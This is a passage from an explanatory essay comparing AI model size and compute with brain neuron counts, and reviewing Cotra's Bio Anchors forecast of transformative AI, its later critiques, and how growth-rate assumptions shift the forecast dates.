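One reason for the contrast is the range of sizes. Li's largest model has about 12,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, whereas healthy people's neuron counts differ by a factor of about two. Li's test would not be much use over a twofold range either, because it can estimate a model's size from its score only to within a factor of about three.

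### Do better designs make size matter less?

Some design improvements help large networks more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), their results show that the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP of training compute and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

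Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from their experiments to the much larger training runs of 2023 and accounted for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency over the LSTM. Switching from the LSTM to the Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and Chinchilla's rebalancing of parameters and text contributed a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. However, the largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude.

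If this is right, the gains from size and the gains from design can't be neatly separated. The Transformer's advantage would have been modest if networks had stayed small, and enlarging LSTMs would have achieved much less than enlarging Transformers did. The same could be true of brains, where extra neurons may add more capability to a cortex whose wiring can use them.

### Using only part of the network

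Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which divide much of the network into sections called experts and send each token to only a few of them. Such a model has two sizes, its total number of parameters and the smaller number active for any one token.

Li found that total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in these models' factual knowledge, compared with 41% for active parameters. The total is therefore the better guide to what a model knows, while the number of active parameters largely determines the computation per token. Neuron count is similarly an imperfect guide to activity, since the cerebellum has most of the brain's neurons but probably handles a much smaller share of its signals.

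Other models save computation by skipping signals that contribute almost nothing. In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a 2.4-billion-parameter model in which 93.5% of the signals at the relevant stages were inactive. It ran 4.1 times as fast as the ordinary version. Cutting all of its computation by 93.5% would have made it about 15 times as fast.

### Thinking for longer

A model can also do better by computing more when it answers. Reasoning models, which developers introduced in 2024, write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. At two FLOP per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens uses

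2 × 10^11 × 10^4 = 2 × 10^15 FLOP

A model uses as much computation to write 10,000 tokens as a model ten times as large uses to write 1,000. A network's size alone therefore no longer determines how much computation goes into an answer.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November) reports that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Better training and longer answers both contributed to this. A chapter of 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* is titled "Inference scaling wasn't as big as believed", where inference means running a trained model.

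These changes can far outweigh size, as GPT-5 shows. It scored 0.56 points higher than GPT-4.5 on Ho and colleagues' scale. Achieving that improvement by increasing training compute alone would have taken about 28 times as much compute, or between 16 and 106 times as much, depending on which family of models the value of k comes from. But according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model.

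### Is a parameter like a synapse?

Scaling laws use parameters as the measure of a network's size. The closest counterpart to a parameter in the brain, if there is one, is a synapse, so scaling laws are only indirect evidence about neurons. The comparison with synapses is also loose, because an ordinary network uses every parameter for every token, while a synapse may carry a signal once a second or less.

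Whether a model or the brain looks larger can depend on what is measured. Li cites estimates that a model can store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could hold 400 to 800 gigabytes. That is several times the 100 gigabytes that Steven Byrnes set as his limit for the whole human brain, but the brain has about 60 times as many synapses as the model has parameters.

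In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky put GPT-3 slightly below a mouse brain in size and said it would have to grow 100 to 1,000 times to come within range of a human brain. The largest model in Li's sample is only nine times as large as GPT-3. GPT-3 can write an essay but can't find its way through a field as a mouse can, so we can't infer much about what one can do from the size of the other.

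### Turning brain compute into a date

Karnofsky was explaining Ajeya Cotra's forecast, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), usually called Bio Anchors. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra warned that the report's estimates were "very much in flux" when she announced it in *Draft report on AI timelines*.

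She asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and when a developer would be able to afford it. The lifetime anchor described earlier was one of her six answers to the first question. She gave more weight to three neural network anchors, which use the formula

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × training examples × subjective seconds per example

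A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much information as a person does in a second. Cotra started with Carlsmith's figure for the brain and assumed the model would need to be about ten times as large. She estimated the number of parameters from the usual ratio in neural networks, then used scaling laws to estimate how many training examples a network of that size would need.

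The last term, the horizon length, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. It might be a second for predicting the next word, but could be years for running a company. Cotra considered values from one second to a billion seconds.

Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* gives the following figures:

| Anchor | Typical training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
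|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of one person | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome (as many parameters as the human genome has bytes) | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution (all computation by nervous systems since the first neurons) | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six estimates were far too low. She then projected how quickly algorithms would improve, chips would get cheaper and companies would increase their spending. The result was an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

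### What went wrong?

By February 2026, when Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most estimates for artificial general intelligence ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He blamed the difference mainly on one number. Cotra had expected effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. Later data put the growth at 10.7-fold. She had assumed that efficiency would improve 1.3-fold a year, and it had improved 3.0-fold. That accounts for about three quarters of the error in the growth rate:

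log(3.0 / 1.3) / log(10.7 / 3.6) ≈ 0.77

Cotra had relied mostly on a study of image-recognition models, whose efficiency doubled every 16 months, a 1.7-fold increase per year. She assumed a slower rate because she expected general abilities to improve more slowly than performance on a narrow test. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of her model than on any other.

Alexander's corrected figures may still be too low. Epoch AI's November 2026 figures show training compute for leading language models growing fivefold a year since 2020, compared with 3.6-fold in his review. Estimates of yearly efficiency gains vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites two- to sixfold, and Ho and colleagues estimate sixfold. Epoch AI's Anson Ho now guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold, and thinks much of the improvement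 comes from better data. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, but only for capabilities that other models have already reached.

A simplified calculation shows how much these differences matter. It starts with GPT-3, which took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and asks when effective compute reaches the medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10^34:

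years = log(3 × 10^34 / 10^23) / log(growth per year)

| Assumptions | Growth in compute | Growth in efficiency | Anchor reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's in 2020 | 2.8-fold | 1.3-fold | 2041 |
| Alexander's corrected figures | 3.6-fold | 3-fold | 2031 |
| Latest compute figure, moderate efficiency | 5-fold | 3-fold | 2030 |
| Latest compute figure, Ho's best guess | 5-fold | 10-fold | 2027 |
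| Latest compute figure, MIRI's estimate | 5-fold | 60-fold | 2025 |

Cotra's actual median was later than 2041, partly because she expected growth to slow and gave some weight to higher anchors. The result for Alexander's figures is close to that of a fuller calculation he cites, in which the same correction moved a related model's forecast from 2043 to 2030.

### Were the anchors themselves sound?

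A critic on LessWrong replied that Alexander had let the anchors off too lightly. If a calculation multiplies five guesses, each wrong by a factor of about two in a random direction, the result will typically be wrong by a factor of

2^√5 ≈ 4.7

That is good enough for many purposes, but the method fails if one of the guesses is unrelated to what it is supposed to measure. The critic's example was the evolution anchor, which is almost entirely computation by nematode worms. Alexander had argued that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the forecast. The critic answered that if a method can produce the worm estimate, there is little reason to trust its other estimates.

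The critic also thought reasoning models had changed how AI progress depends on compute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early critic of Bio Anchors, had warned that new methods would do this. Alexander considers the change too small to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind.

Alexander has the better explanation of why the forecast was late, but a better date doesn't validate the anchors. Suppose transformative AI arrives in 2030, after compute has grown fivefold a year for ten years. If efficiency grew threefold a year, the training requirement was about 10^35 FLOP by 2020 standards, which is close to the medium-horizon anchor. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the requirement was about 10^40 FLOP, which is close to the evolution anchor. The date alone could not show which anchor was right. It is also too early to score the original forecast, which allowed some chance of transformative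 AI before 2030.

Forecasters have since found more direct evidence than comparisons with the brain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its compute requirement on the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved its forecast dates slightly earlier. Cotra now works at METR, which measures these task lengths. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her software engineering forecasts from that January already felt "much too conservative".

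### Would a better neuron count have helped?

A better neuron count would have moved the forecast by a few months at most. At Alexander's corrected growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, doubling the compute requirement delays the date by

log(2) / log(10.7) ≈ 0.29 years

or three and a half months. That covers the whole factor of two between estimates of the brain's neuron count, or a generous allowance for a child's extra synapses. In the neural network anchors, a larger brain also implies more training examples. If both double, the requirement quadruples and the delay is seven months.

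Adding back the neurons that the mediodorsal thalamus loses after birth would raise the estimate of brain compute by 0.1%. That would delay the date by about four hours, or seven if the number of training examples increases too. Correcting only Cotra's efficiency figure moves the date in the simplified calculation from 2041 to 2033.

A different view of what neurons do could change the date more. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. Raising the training requirement by the same factor would delay the date by five or six years.

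Their forecast of 0.4% also depends on other estimates. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, including cheap robots and the avoidance of wars and pandemics. The brain estimate is used in one step, that AI would become cheap enough to run, which they gave a 16% chance. If that step were certain, the forecast would still be only 2.5%.
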